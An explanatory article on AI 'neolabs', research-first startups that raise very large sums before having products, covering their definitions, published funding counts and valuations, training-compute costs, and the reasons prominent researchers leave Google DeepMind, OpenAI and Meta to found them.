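# AI neolabs: research companies that raise large sums before they have a product

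## What is an AI neolab?

AI neolabs are young companies that raise large sums for artificial-intelligence research before they have anything to sell. On 22 October 2026, newspapers in India and Argentina explained them to general readers. Business Standard's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026) described well-known researchers leaving technology companies to set up their own laboratories. It said some of these laboratories want to build "safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks and still does what people intend. In *Neolabs*, an article for the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, Velázquez wrote that these firms strongly attracted big technology companies and venture funds despite having no product to offer.

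### Definitions in use

Investors and reporters use the word "neolab" most, and they don't quite agree on what it means. In *Radical Reads*, Kotite and Rosenberg (2026), partners at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, define a neolab as a startup that focuses on long-term technical breakthroughs and whose founders typically come from leading AI companies or universities. Their firm owns shares in neolabs such as World Labs and Periodic Labs. The definition sets no limit on revenue, age or size, so it could include a lab with thousands of customers that still focuses on breakthroughs.

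NEA, another venture firm with neolabs in its portfolio, puts more weight on money and timing. In *The Neolab Wild West*, an essay for the firm, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) describe research-first companies that raise $50 million to $500 million before they have revenue, and whose investors must wait five to seven years for a commercial signal. They also expect a neolab to specialise in one field, own training data for it, such as protein structures, and have a reliable way to check a model's answers. They contrast such companies with "frontier generalists", which in their view include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. This is odd, because Safe Superintelligence is most other people's first example of a neolab, and an earlier passage in the essay treats those same four companies as nearly the whole "Neolab market". The narrower definition suits an investor in specialised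 labs such as CuspAI, which works on new materials.

The press uses the term more loosely. In a Wall Street Journal article, Kate Clark defined neolabs as startups that put long-term research and new AI models ahead of immediate profits (reposted on a blog; Low, 2026, *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*). The Information, a technology news site, described them as labs that hope to exploit approaches OpenAI and Anthropic may have overlooked. Neither definition specifies how long "long-term" is or how much profit would disqualify a lab.

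These accounts broadly describe a neolab as a young, research-first AI company that raises large sums before it has significant revenue, usually with prominent researchers as its founders. The boundaries of the category are loose, which is partly why published counts range from 29 labs to 119.

### Money first, product later

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, knowing that most will fail and hoping that one or two will make up for the rest. A company's first substantial sale of shares is its seed round. The price investors pay for their shares implies a price for the whole company, called its valuation. In November 2025, The Information reported that Humans&, a neolab that wants to build AI to help people collaborate, was seeking money at a valuation of $4 billion before the investment ("pre-money"). In January 2026, according to Low's repost, it raised $480 million at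 a valuation of $4.48 billion. The second valuation equals the first plus the new cash ("post-money"), and the new investors hold a little under 11 percent of the company.

An ordinary software startup spends its seed money on a first version of a product, then tries to sell it and uses the sales figures to persuade investors to put in more. Large rounds come late, and investors have traditionally judged them on the size and growth of revenue, as Joshi and colleagues note. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Silicon Valley venture firm Leonis Capital, explains why investors liked this order. A software company could find a product that people wanted for a few million dollars. Its backers could tell from usage and revenue within months whether things were working, and each further dollar bought visible progress.

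A neolab starts from a technical hypothesis and gathers researchers, computing power and capital to test it before working out what its product and market will be. For example, Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student, went to investors in the autumn of 2025 with a lab called Flapping Airplanes and an idea for a new way to train AI models. He had no conventional pitch, no idea for a hit product and no near-term plan to make money. According to Clark's article, as reposted by Low, the lab raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in January 2026, when it had 11 employees.

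First rounds have grown larger since. Dina (2026) reported in September that Emulate, a new company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise $700 million (*Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news feed, relayed a Financial Times report that Discovery Loop, the company of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, had raised a $1.2 billion seed round led by Radical Ventures. Discovery Loop had hired 43 people, so it raised about $28 million per employee, and a software startup might once have reached its first customers on a fraction of that amount.

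Venture funds seldom used to pay for expensive research with distant rewards. Universities and the research arms of large companies did that work, and startups looked for ways to make money from the results. "A venture-backed lab—this is a new thing," Pete Sonsini of the venture firm Laude Ventures told Clark. The Leonis report attributes the change to a difference between AI and most other hard technology. In those other fields, a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it sells anything, and its central idea can take years to test. AI models carry the same research risk, but a lab that makes a breakthrough can reach paying customers within months. The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on the examples of OpenAI and Anthropic, which 新浪科技's translation cites as proof. Most of the 119 labs in Leonis's own data have yet to reach the commercial stage.

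### What training is, and why it costs so much

A neolab spends a large part of its money on computing. An AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. To train a language model, engineers feed it text and have it predict the next piece, which is a word or part of a word. At first, its predictions are no better than chance. For each batch of text, a program measures how far off the predictions were and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this until it has processed trillions of pieces.

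No single step is hard; the cost comes from the number of steps. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every piece of text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text, which is large but not extreme:

6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A specialised chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 475 years to do this. Five thousand such chips, wired together to share results, would take about five weeks. The industry calls this capacity "compute", and a lab has to buy it or rent it in a data centre.

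Researchers train many models to test a new idea, and throw most of them away, before they trust the idea with a large budget. Running a finished model also takes compute. Radical Ventures estimates that training and running models together typically account for well over half of a neolab's spending. This partly explains why the money has to come first. Two programmers can try out an idea for an app on their own laptops, but a team with a new theory of how to train large models can't learn much about it until somebody pays for the chips. Compute costs vary between labs. One of Flapping Airplanes' early interests, for example, is training models on less data, which could lower the lab's costs if it works.

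### Precedents, and the start of the present wave

Investors take the idea seriously because two companies that began as research groups without products are now frontier labs, which are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind is another frontier lab.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever among its founders. It explored broadly for a few years, then bet on the unproven idea that the transformer, a type of neural network, would become far more capable if it were made much larger and trained on more text. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, turned OpenAI into a consumer business. Likomanova argues in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, a post for Radical Ventures, that from 2018 to 2022 OpenAI worked much as neolabs do today. In 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other researchers left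 OpenAI and started Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Radical Ventures reasonably calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs", since they show that a new team can reach the frontier. They are weak evidence of how often new teams succeed, because nobody cites the research groups that failed, and the firm itself expects most neolabs to fall short. OpenAI and Anthropic also faced different conditions from today's neolabs. By the firm's figures, the two together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT. Safe Superintelligence alone has raised a reported $8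 billion, and it has to compete for staff and chips with dozens of similar labs as well as with the two companies it hopes to emulate.

The present wave began with Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The frontier seemed closed to newcomers at the time, because training had become too expensive for most startups and the big cloud companies had already chosen their partners, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Sutskever raised $1 billion within four months, without a product or a public plan. The early group also includes World Labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which is led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Venture funding for makers of AI models outside the frontier labs had stayed below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024, according to Radical Ventures, and rose sharply starting with Safe Superintelligence.

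The companies existed before the name did. In the second week of November 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi published "Investors Chase Neolabs to Outflank OpenAI, Anthropic" in The Information. That week, one of the site's newsletters described research-focused labs "dubbed neolabs" and another referred to "so-called 'neolabs'", which suggests that the reporters had picked the term up from someone else. On 12 November, The Information's daily show put the new group's fundraising at $2.5 billion. The word was in quotation marks in the headline of Inc.'s *How 'Neolabs' Are Betting Against the OpenAI Model* (2025) that December, and in Clark's article the following month. By June 2026, Radical Ventures and NEA were both using it simply as the name of a market, in essays that end by inviting neolab founders to get in touch.

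### Borderline cases

Neolab founders can also come from universities. Stefano Ermon, a computer science professor at Stanford, raised $50 million for Inception, which develops an alternative way of generating text and code. Neither he nor Spector needed frontier lab experience to count as a neolab founder. If Inception is a borderline case, it is because of the amount it raised, which is at the very bottom of NEA's range. An academic spin-out with the same ambitions and a $5 million round would probably just be called a startup.

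Drug-discovery and robotics companies are harder to classify. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company of DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, raised $2.1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Lila Sciences raised a $200 million seed round and then $235 million more to build laboratories for testing its models' hypotheses, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). Both do years of research before they can expect large sales, and Joshi and colleagues insist that Isomorphic is a true model-building lab and more than a biotech startup that uses AI. But long before anyone spoke of neolabs, biotechnology companies were raising money years ahead of any product. A drug company must also get its drugs through clinical trials before it can sell them, however good its model is. Leonis counts both robotics and AI-for-science companies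 as neolabs. Radical Ventures seems to use a narrower definition. It lists 13 model makers in North America and Europe that have raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025, including drug-discovery and self-driving companies, and calls eight of them neolabs.

Some companies described as neolabs already sell products. Likomanova counts the French company Mistral as a neolab, although it has paying business customers. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released anything, and has since launched Tinker, a platform developers use to adapt AI models for their own purposes. "Neolab" makes more sense as a stage in a company's development than as a permanent type. OpenAI left that stage when ChatGPT's customers began to shape what its researchers worked on. The change is much harder to date for a lab like Thinking Machines, which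 has one platform on the market but still owes most of its valuation to research it has yet to do.

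## How many neolabs are there, and how much have they raised?

There is no official register of neolabs, so every published total depends on the compiler's own criteria. The Economist's list, as reported by Business Standard, covered labs that opened within a two-year period. Two venture firms, Radical Ventures and Leonis Capital, also made counts. Radical Ventures owns shares in 15 makers of AI models, and Leonis Capital's figures appear in a translation by Sina Tech (新浪科技). Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, listed only labs that had no product and put their combined valuation near $130 billion.

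| Who counted | Date | Which labs count | Labs | Money raised | Products or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, via Business Standard | Reported October 2026 | Labs that opened over two years | 29 | $23 billion | Under 35% had a commercial offering; slightly more than half had published code |
| Radical Ventures | June 2026 | Research-first startups; start date unclear | More than 40 | More than $40 billion | No figure |
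| Leonis Capital, via 新浪科技 | September 2026 | Labs that took investment since 2024, including robotics, defence and Chinese companies | 119 | $94.3 billion | 16 disclosed revenue |
| Oren Etzioni | Before June 2026 | Labs without a product | 12 | More than $29 billion | No products |

Of the 29 labs, under 35 percent is at most ten, and slightly more than half is 15 or 16. The code the labs published was often a research demonstration. Leonis's share is much lower, at 13 percent, but it counts only labs that disclosed revenue. A lab can have paying customers and keep its sales private, so some of the 103 labs that disclosed no revenue may well be earning it.

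### Why the totals differ

Leonis's total is about four times The Economist's, mostly because Leonis counts more companies as neolabs. The average lab has raised almost the same amount on both lists, roughly $790 million.

The counts differ partly because The Economist selected labs by when they opened, and Leonis by when they raised money. Leonis can therefore include Mistral, which dates from 2023, because of its later funding rounds. In June 2026, Radical Ventures described $40 billion raised in the "three years" after Safe Superintelligence appeared in June 2024. Only two years had passed, so the exact start date of its count is unclear.

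The choice of fields matters more. Leonis includes humanoid robots, drug discovery and autonomous defence systems that already have signed contracts. Radical Ventures also goes well beyond general-purpose AI, and attributes only $15 billion to neolabs that pursue general intelligence. If that figure and the $40 billion come from the same list, more than half of the money went to labs with narrower aims. For anyone who defines a neolab as a new attempt at general AI, the better figure is probably the $15 billion, which is about a sixth of Leonis's total.

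The lists also differ on whether to include companies with revenue. Leonis includes Mistral, with about $400 million in annual recurring revenue, and the robotics company Skild, with $30 million. Etzioni's rule would exclude both. Even so, his twelve labs had raised more than The Economist's 29. At least $6 billion of his total must be money that The Economist didn't count, because it either left out the company or treated a round differently.

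A single company can also change the total. Project Prometheus, an AI company with funding from Jeff Bezos, raised $12 billion in June 2026, according to Webull's *OpenAI, xAI, Project Prometheus Fuel $463 Billion Venture Funding Surge*. The round came after Etzioni's list and would have increased his total by about two fifths. Leonis discusses Prometheus among the neolabs. The Economist's total of $23 billion can't include that round. If it did, Prometheus, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines would account for $22 billion, leaving $1 billion for the other 26 labs, and the British lab Ineffable Intelligence alone raised more than that.

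China poses the same problem. *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models, closed a round of about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, in November 2026. The article doesn't call DeepSeek a neolab, and the company has an app with so many users that it has to ration their use. But anyone who counts both Chinese labs and Mistral would find it hard to justify leaving DeepSeek out. The round would add 16 percent to Leonis's total and 65 percent to The Economist's.

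Finally, an announced sum may include money that investors have promised to pay in stages. Leonis counts disclosed capital, and a lab normally discloses the full size of a round on the day it announces it. All four totals are therefore more reliable as measures of what investors have committed than of what the labs have received.

### How concentrated the money is

In June 2026 Joshi and colleagues put the total private valuation of AI research labs at about $1.68 trillion, with 93.6 percent of it in "frontier generalists". OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence made up nearly all of that share. All other kinds of lab, from biotech to voice, were valued at about $108 billion combined. Joshi and colleagues, whose firm, NEA, invests in specialised labs, use this imbalance to argue for such investments.

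Safe Superintelligence's reported valuation of $32 billion is about 2 percent of the $1.68 trillion total, and the other three companies account for roughly nine tenths. Counting it as a neolab brings the neolabs' combined value to about $140 billion. This is close to Etzioni's figure for only twelve labs, but the two lists cover different companies, so the match may be partly coincidence.

NEA's total was out of date when it appeared, or very soon afterwards. The data company PitchBook (2026) recorded the latest valuations on 30 June as $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. Together they come to $1.82 trillion, more than NEA's figure for all the labs combined. Anthropic has since gone public, and its value alone exceeded NEA's total at the end of its first day of trading. At current prices, the neolabs' share would be even smaller.

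The gap in money raised is narrower but still large. Radical Ventures estimates that the frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion in total, about ten times its figure for neolabs. According to PitchBook, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion by the end of June.

Much of the money in the AI investment boom has gone to companies that are not neolabs. American companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to PitchBook data reported by Axios (2026). Deals of $100 million or more made up over 81 percent of that total. SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026) reports that AI companies raised $355.9 billion. But in the first quarter, four companies that are not neolabs raised $188 billion of the $267.2 billion total, going by the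 deals that SiliconANGLE (2026) listed: $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic, $20 billion for xAI and $16 billion for the self-driving company Waymo.

Funding is also distributed unevenly among neolabs. Safe Superintelligence's reported $8 billion makes up about 35 percent of The Economist's total, and adding Thinking Machines' $2 billion raises the share to 43 percent. The other 27 labs raised about $480 million on average.

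Leonis sorts its 119 labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how quickly a success would bring in customers:

| Cost of testing the idea | Route to customers | Examples | Labs | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow | Superintelligence labs without products, humanoid robots, drug discovery | 60 | 60% |
| High | Fast | General models for business customers, defence systems, large coding models | 24 | 30% |
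| Low | Fast | Small models, formal reasoning, AI-generated media | 26 | 8% |
| Low | Slow | AI for science, probabilistic methods, safety research | 9 | 2% |

Ninety percent of the money has gone to labs whose research is expensive to test. The 26 labs with cheap tests and a fast route to customers, which most resemble ordinary software startups, have raised about $290 million each. The 60 labs with expensive tests and a slow route have raised more than three times as much each. Safety research is in the bottom row, where nine labs have raised just under $2 billion in total. That row excludes labs that aim to build safe superintelligence themselves, because Leonis puts superintelligence labs without products in the top row.

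### Growth by quarter

Almost all of this money is recent. Radical Ventures measures it against the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised before ChatGPT. By June 2026, the firm estimated, neolabs had raised roughly seven times that sum in a year and nearly five times in the last two quarters. In dollars:

- last four quarters: 7 × $5.3 billion ≈ $37 billion
- last two quarters: 5 × $5.3 billion ≈ $26 billion
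- the two quarters before those: $37 billion − $26 billion ≈ $11 billion

Funding therefore more than doubled from one half-year to the next, consistent with the firm's statement that financing was "doubling every two quarters". It also means neolabs had raised only a few billion dollars before the middle of 2025. They had raised most of the money less than a year before Radical Ventures counted it, and some had barely had time to hire people and rent chips, so the small number of products on The Economist's list is weak evidence of failure.

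The growth rate calls for some caution because it is a rounded multiple from a firm that profits when other investors want shares in neolabs. The firm's quarterly curve also covers all model makers outside the frontier labs, including any that aren't neolabs. A few huge deals can also double the total. Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence is nearly half of what all neolabs raised in the earlier of those two half-years. If the pace continued, neolabs would raise about $50 billion in the second half of 2026 and $100 billion in the first half of 2027. Leonis's larger total from September doesn't show whether they are on course, because it covers different companies.

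### Billion-dollar rounds and where they happen

Eight of the 13 companies on Radical Ventures' list of billion-dollar rounds in North America and Europe are neolabs. The firm gives the United States the majority and Canada, Britain and continental Europe "nearly half". Oddly, it then names seven companies from outside the United States, which is more than half of 13:

- Britain: Isomorphic Labs, Wayve and Ineffable Intelligence
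- continental Europe: Mistral and Advanced Machine Intelligence, the lab of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun
- Canada: Cohere and Waabi

The American majority may refer to dollars. The firm also doesn't mark which eight are neolabs, but it uses Ineffable Intelligence and Advanced Machine Intelligence as examples of neolab research. If it excludes the other five, the remaining six neolabs are all American. That would leave out Mistral, which Likomanova treats as a neolab in a post for the same firm.

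The total raised by British neolabs depends heavily on how broadly the term is defined. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) recorded $25.6 billion of venture investment in Europe in the second quarter of 2026, across 1,636 deals. Three British AI companies raised $4.5 billion of it: $2.1 billion for Isomorphic Labs, $1.3 billion for the self-driving company Wayve and $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. A broad definition counts all three as neolabs, while a narrow one counts only Ineffable Intelligence, which reduces the total from these deals to $1.1 billion.

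Leonis covers China too, and finds that the United States and China together hold 83 percent of the disclosed capital, or about $78 billion. That leaves about $16 billion for labs elsewhere. Radical Ventures' list of billion-dollar rounds includes no Chinese companies, so it is a poor guide to Europe's worldwide share.

### Rounds since October 2026

Three neolabs announced rounds within three weeks that autumn:

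- **Mirendil** raised $1 billion on 12 November, after a seed round of $200 million. Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital led the new round, and the company disclosed no valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). The Wall Street Journal put it at $5 billion, citing people familiar with the deal, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) noted.
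- **Noeri**, which Stanford professors started, launched with $110 million from Menlo and Nvidia, according to Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*.
- **Discovery Loop** closed its $1.2 billion seed round on 2 December. Khosla Ventures was a lead backer alongside Radical Ventures, and more than 200 individuals also invested, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). In September the company had planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion.

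All three labs want AI systems to take over part of the work of improving AI. Together they raised $2.3 billion in three weeks, a tenth of what The Economist counted for 29 labs over two years. If DeepSeek counts as a neolab, the three-week total is about $17 billion.

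## Why do leading researchers leave large companies to start neolabs?

In June 2026, Radical Ventures counted more than 40 neolab founders who had come from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs in its comparison combined. The firm attributes this to the decade DeepMind spent attracting the best researchers with successes such as AlphaGo, which beat top human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

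That is plausible, but DeepMind also had more people who could leave. OpenAI and Anthropic grew from a much smaller base, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Anthropic also loses very few staff. In 2025 it hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to figures the data company Zeki shared with Nolan. A fairer comparison would divide the number of founders who came from each lab by the number of researchers it has employed, but Radical Ventures gives only totals.

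Leonis Capital looked at 284 founders of 119 labs in the United States, China and Europe. According to a Chinese version of its report published by Sina Tech (新浪科技), many of the American founders had worked at Google, OpenAI or Meta. Chinese founders more often come from universities, and European founders are largely former DeepMind employees.

Some neolab founders have never worked for a company. Radical Ventures lists Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon as universities where whole teams of them form and raise money. The amount of money on offer probably explains why they started labs, since they had no employer to be frustrated with.

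Most people who leave a large lab don't start a company. Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The remaining 40 percent went elsewhere, including to neolabs. In June 2026, two of DeepMind's best-known researchers left for rivals within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

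### Four departures

**Jeff Dean** joined Google in 1999, when it had about 20 employees, and became its chief scientist. On 5 August 2026, Google announced that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate the cycle of proposing experiments, running them and learning from the results. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* reports that Dean told Wired the idea had come together only in recent weeks.

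Dean and his three co-founders had worked together long before they had the idea for the company. All four were Google veterans, and they had worked with one another for between 14 and 30 years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Sanjay Ghemawat had built much of Google's early search infrastructure with Dean. Quoc Le had co-founded Google Brain, an AI research team, and Oriol Vinyals had helped lead the development of AlphaStar, a system that beat professional players of the video game StarCraft.

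They left at a bad time for Google. Vinyals and Dean both described themselves online as co-leads of Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. The next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was already months late. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control of the lab on the same day, although a Google spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The Decoder suspected that there was more to Dean's exit because his announcement didn't thank Google, but Dean then posted a farewell message thanking his colleagues, which largely undercuts that reasoning.

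Dean gave the New York Times his own reason, which was that outside a public company, the team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Dean also likes small teams. In a speech to computer science graduates that June, he said that with software "small groups of people can build things that have enormous impact".

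Dean had little trouble assembling a team. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), he wrote that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch. Before they had an office, the founders held more than 400 in-person interviews, mostly over coffee. Three of the team's 43 members hold the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award. Dean estimates that the team is at least ten times as productive per person as teams he has seen elsewhere, though he doesn't say how he measured this.

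Alphabet, Google's parent company, helped fund Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round, according to a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg carried in December 2026. The individual investors included the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who have their own neolabs, also invested.

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He left DeepMind in early 2026 after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its $1.1 billion seed round valued the company at $5.1 billion. Silver wants to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing systems, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026).

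As Kahn's title indicates, Silver made six new hires co-founders of Ineffable Intelligence in September, months after the company began. They included Lasse Espeholt and Wojciech Czarnecki, both formerly of DeepMind. Czarnecki had been chief technology officer of another startup, Fundamental, as recently as August. The co-founder title probably helps with recruitment, but it also makes any count of founders a little arbitrary, since the company went from one founder to seven.

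Yann LeCun, who set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, is probably the clearest example of a founder who left because he disagreed with his employer's main line of research. For years before he left, he argued publicly that language models would not reach human-level intelligence by themselves, while Meta invested heavily in them. He then started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) to build world models, which predict the next state of an environment instead of the next piece of text.

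**Miles Wang** had a much shorter career behind him. He left Harvard for OpenAI in March 2024 and worked on reinforcement learning there. In July 2026 he was in talks to raise about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery company with no name or product, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Dina (2026) in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*. Several colleagues planned to join him. The company might look for new uses for approved drugs or for drug candidates that failed in earlier trials. Wang disputed the figures and the description of the company but offered no corrections. If the figures were roughly right, he could attract a valuation that most startups never reach after two years at OpenAI.

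### Compute and product pressure

Likomanova, who works on recruitment at Radical Ventures, divides the causes of the departures into "push" factors, such as lab politics, and "pull" factors, such as the money and freedom available outside. Investors tend to stress the push factors. They have an interest in doing so, since the case for investing in neolabs is stronger if researchers leave because large companies neglect good ideas than if they leave mainly because investors offer them a lot of money.

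The Leonis report gives investors' usual explanation, which is that researchers leave to get more compute for their ideas. A large lab has a limited number of chips, which its managers divide between projects. A researcher who believes in an idea more strongly than the managers do may get too few chips to test it. Outside investors can then pay for the test directly.

A DeepMind engineer's account gives some support for this. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites the engineer as saying that when something at Google underperforms, the company reorganises and shifts compute and priorities to fix it. In 2026 Google needed to fix Gemini's coding skills, so a researcher with an unrelated long-term idea could easily have lost out. But the engineer was describing Google's habits and had not left to start a lab.

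Leaving doesn't give researchers access to more chips in total. Likomanova acknowledges that the big companies still have the most compute and the best pay. Founders gain the right to decide how to use a smaller supply. Dean credits his team's progress partly to "the right compute resources" and the freedom to build quickly, which fits this account. Yet Google agreed to supply Discovery Loop's compute for at least the first year, so it is hard to explain his departure simply as Google refusing to run the experiments. Selling computing power to a company in which Google owns shares is a different decision from giving it to an internal team, though.

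Complaints about product work are better documented. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind also made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened internal reviews and could hold back strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so this removed one reason to prefer DeepMind to a better-paid job.

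AlphaFold shows the same shift. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the original paper's authors to other work over the previous year, including projects related to Gemini. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left. But Jumper and two co-authors, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic, which has many products to sell, so getting away from commercial work can't have been their only motive.

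Product pressure alone also doesn't explain the timing well. Google began its race to catch up with ChatGPT in late 2022, while neolabs raised most of their money after the middle of 2025. Frustration can take years to build up, but funding rose sharply just when founders started leaving in large numbers. Researchers may have been willing to leave because of product pressure, and able to leave when they did because of the funding.

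### Belief in new ideas

Many founders say that progress now depends more on new research ideas than on larger models. Safe Superintelligence's founder, Ilya Sutskever, said, "We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research again". His statement is about how to make better AI and would apply equally to a company with no products, although Likomanova quotes it as a sign that researchers are reacting against product-driven companies.

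She adds her own argument that large companies have little incentive to abandon transformer models after spending billions on them, even though good human-written training text is running low and larger models may bring smaller gains. A new lab has no such investment to protect.

The first part of the argument fits LeCun well. It fits Dean less well, because his former employer invested in his idea and OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate research. Silver's approach is closer to out of favour than new, since it comes from DeepMind's own past. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had just released models that significantly advanced the state of the art. Language models may not keep improving at the same rate, but these releases make "scaling is over" a poor reason, by itself, for leaving.

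### Disagreement over safety

Likomanova also points to a split between people who want to release products quickly and people who put long-term safety first. Founders of a new company can structure it around their own view. Safe Superintelligence is one example, and Anthropic was an earlier one.

But several researchers who resigned over safety or ethics in 2026 did not start neolabs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to work on independent evaluations of AI, as Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) reported. Alex Turner had resigned from DeepMind's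 safety team in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

Coxon's reasoning also counts against founding a neolab. He no longer believed that any single lab could safely build the systems that the labs are racing towards, and a new lab would add another competitor. Coxon attributes the opposite view to Anthropic, that careful people should build powerful AI because less careful people will build it anyway, and calls it a "hubristic gamble". Researchers who leave over safety therefore have a good reason to start a rival only if they think the problem is how one company behaves rather than the race itself.

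Dean's public reason for leaving is that he wants to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world faster, which has little to do with this dispute. Turner tried to recruit him as an ally against the Pentagon deal, but nothing in Nolan's account suggests that the deal played a part in Dean's departure.

### Ownership of shares

Founders have little reason to mention money in public, and most of the evidence about it comes from other people. DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for companies that hadn't yet had an IPO (a first sale of shares to the public), hoping to become very rich when they did. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one said. They were talking about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the incentive is stronger for someone who starts a lab and owns a large part of it.

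Ineffable Intelligence gives an idea of the sums. Its seed investors paid $1.1 billion for shares in a company worth $5.1 billion after the deal:

- investors' share: $1.1 billion ÷ $5.1 billion ≈ 22 percent
- everyone else's share: $5.1 billion − $1.1 billion = $4 billion

That $4 billion belongs to Silver, his staff and anyone else who already had shares, and it exists only on paper until they sell. Still, even the most senior Alphabet employee would find it very hard to acquire a comparable stake within a year.

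The Leonis report treats shares as the main tool for hiring, too. A neolab that wants a senior researcher from OpenAI or DeepMind may have to compete with a retention offer worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It can't match that in cash, so it offers shares, which a high valuation makes look more valuable. Leonis advises anyone who wants to predict the next neolabs to find out who is ready to leave which frontier lab and how much that person's shares are worth. This is an investor's view, and it doesn't account for people like Coxon, who left the industry.

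### How employers respond

The simplest way for large companies to keep researchers is to pay them more. Google has given some DeepMind staff large retention and equity bonuses, an engineer told Nolan, after raising pay earlier when Meta was making aggressive offers to researchers. Employees said the extra money hadn't made up for burnout, and one had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Higher pay also does little for a researcher who wants to choose what to work on.

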